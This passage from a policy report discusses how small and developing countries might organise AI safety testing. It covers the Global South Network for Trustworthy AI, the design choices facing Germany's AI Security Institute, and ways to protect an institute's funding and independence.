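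The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which research and civil society organisations launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, needs no treaty. Its founding partners are Digital Futures Lab and International Innovation Corps, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch lists five initial projects:

- tests of AI in several languages;
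- a classification of harms related to gender, to improve incident reports;
- guidelines for public procurement;
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on labour markets;
- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

This is close to the programme that a developing country might want from its own institute. Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, expects that many countries in the Global South will not have an institute in the near future. She argues that because civil society organisations work close to the people who use AI, they can find risks that laboratory tests miss. Chair gave the example of a farming tool whose male voice might increase the risk of violence against women where gender inequality is high, a risk that a visiting engineer would be unlikely to think of.

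However, the network can only write procurement guidelines. It has no authority to make a ministry follow them or hand over clinic records. Foreign security agencies are also unlikely to send it confidential warnings. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, pointed out that other groups were starting similar networks in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He wanted them to coordinate and focus on problems that require work across borders. Otherwise, small teams could spend their time attending several networks' meetings instead of testing.

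Most small states would probably do better with a few people inside government working with a regional body or network than with either alone. On the same assumptions as before, three technical specialists and one other employee could run the 20 agent tests and the language programme for about $360,000 a year if they rented no processors and ran no field experiment. They could use shared tests and a foreign institute's findings, while keeping an official contact for emergencies and a claim to government records. Larger countries that buy a lot of AI have better reasons to pay for a full institute.

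### Germany's institute

Deciding to have an institute still leaves much to be settled, as Germany shows. Its National Security Council made that decision on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), the subject gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers might use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system.

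The German government began with a "virtual" institute that draws on two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). Pralle and colleagues report that this core was already working in early August, about two months after the decision. A new organisation would probably not have had a director by then.

The institute's scope is less clear. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the government plans a second phase covering more subjects, including AI's opportunities. Bitkom wants the institute to study only frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave employment, consumer protection, privacy and ethics to other bodies. By contrast, Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial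 Intelligence want the institute to work on privacy, ethics and the use of AI in jobs, healthcare and public services.

Even an institute with a narrow mandate faces difficult choices about its scope. Pralle and colleagues suggest including specialised systems such as genome language models, which are not general-purpose but might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. However, a broad definition of the frontier could overstretch the staff. If the scope is left open, developers may also refuse early access because they think their scientific partner could later become a regulator.

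Ties to existing agencies add to this problem. BNetzA enforces the EU's AI Act in Germany, so a developer might fear that information it gave the institute voluntarily would lead to an investigation. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and withhold confidential details about individual developers. This would protect the institute's access, but an agency could then miss a serious fault that the institute had found.

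Pay is another obstacle, because German rules generally prevent federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues therefore favour a state-owned limited company, or GmbH, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation. The research centre KIRA has lobbied for the same legal form, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register.

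A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it has compelling reasons to pay more, and allows it to carry 30% of its annual federal funding across financial years. The institute would need similar legislation, because becoming a company would not automatically give it these freedoms.

Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year afterwards, with payments conditional on hiring excellent staff. At the end of October the German government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a notice from the Bundestag's news service.

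Munich, Saarbrücken, Dresden, Darmstadt and Bonn all had supporters as the site for Germany's institute, and the state of Saarland offered to help with the rent. The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises, and has not decided where the second phase will be. Countries may compete in the same way over a regional institute, so governments planning one should agree on a host early.

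Some of Germany's choices would suit a poorer state. Borrowing staff from existing agencies is quick and cheap, and it lets a government find out how much work there is before creating a new organisation. Letting an institute carry unspent money into the next year costs nothing and would help with field experiments, which rarely fit a financial year. Higher pay for a few technical posts may also be necessary, since good engineers can often work remotely for foreign companies. Bitkom's idea of releasing money as staff arrive would reduce the risk of paying for unfilled posts.

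Other parts would not transfer well. The €75 million that Bitkom wants each year would pay for roughly 50 of the modest programmes described above. A poorer state also has less reason to keep its institute separate from regulators, because it is unlikely to get early access to frontier models either way, and a health regulator's right to inspect records may be more useful than a developer's goodwill.

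### Protecting an institute's independence

A separate legal form does not make an institute independent. If Germany sets up a limited company (GmbH), the federal government will be its only shareholder, appoint its director and be able to give it instructions. The company could hire quickly and pay well while still doing what the minister wanted.

The US centre's troubles suggest that a statute protects an institute better if it sets the institute's purpose, the director's term and the grounds for dismissal. But that protection depends on the courts and legislature upholding the statute. Where they are weak, a government could add outside checks, such as having the national audit office review the institute or a university hold copies of its data and reports.

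The institute also needs predictable funding. Canada committed funding to its institute for five years, whereas Congress decides the US centre's budget annually. A long commitment makes it harder for ministers to punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the next budget, though it also makes a failing institute harder to close. An independent review in the fourth year would help the government decide fairly whether to renew the funding.

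Dependence on AI companies is harder to remove. Wählisch warns that an institute may lose cooperation if it criticises a developer too strongly. Other parts of government can depend on these companies too. HM Treasury announced up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, in the same package as the UK institute's extra £120 million. The credits give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models the institute tests.

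A duty to publish would make pressure easier to detect. The law could require a report within 60 days of each completed test, including tests that find nothing wrong. Staff could withhold details that would help an attacker, but they would have to publish the general result and explain why they left details out. Wählisch also notes that companies can mention government testing in their own reports without revealing what the testers found. An institute could prevent this by letting companies mention its testing only if they allow it to publish a summary.

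Publication doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a finding. Wählisch wants Germany to settle in advance who can demand a correction, when regulators must get involved, and when officials should inform the public. A ministry buying a product could be required to answer the institute's report in writing before it signs the contract.

Finally, the institute should be separate from bodies that promote AI, so that no manager with adoption targets can delay reports of bad results. If a country is too small for two organisations, the institute's director could report to the audit office or a parliamentary committee instead of the technology ministry.

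The institute needs outside scrutiny as well. Wählisch cites the UK institute's July 2026 cyber testing incident to argue that an institute's security should face the same scrutiny as an AI company's, with an independent process for reviewing serious incidents. A small institute could ask a foreign partner to do these reviews, under an agreement that lets the partner publish its conclusions.
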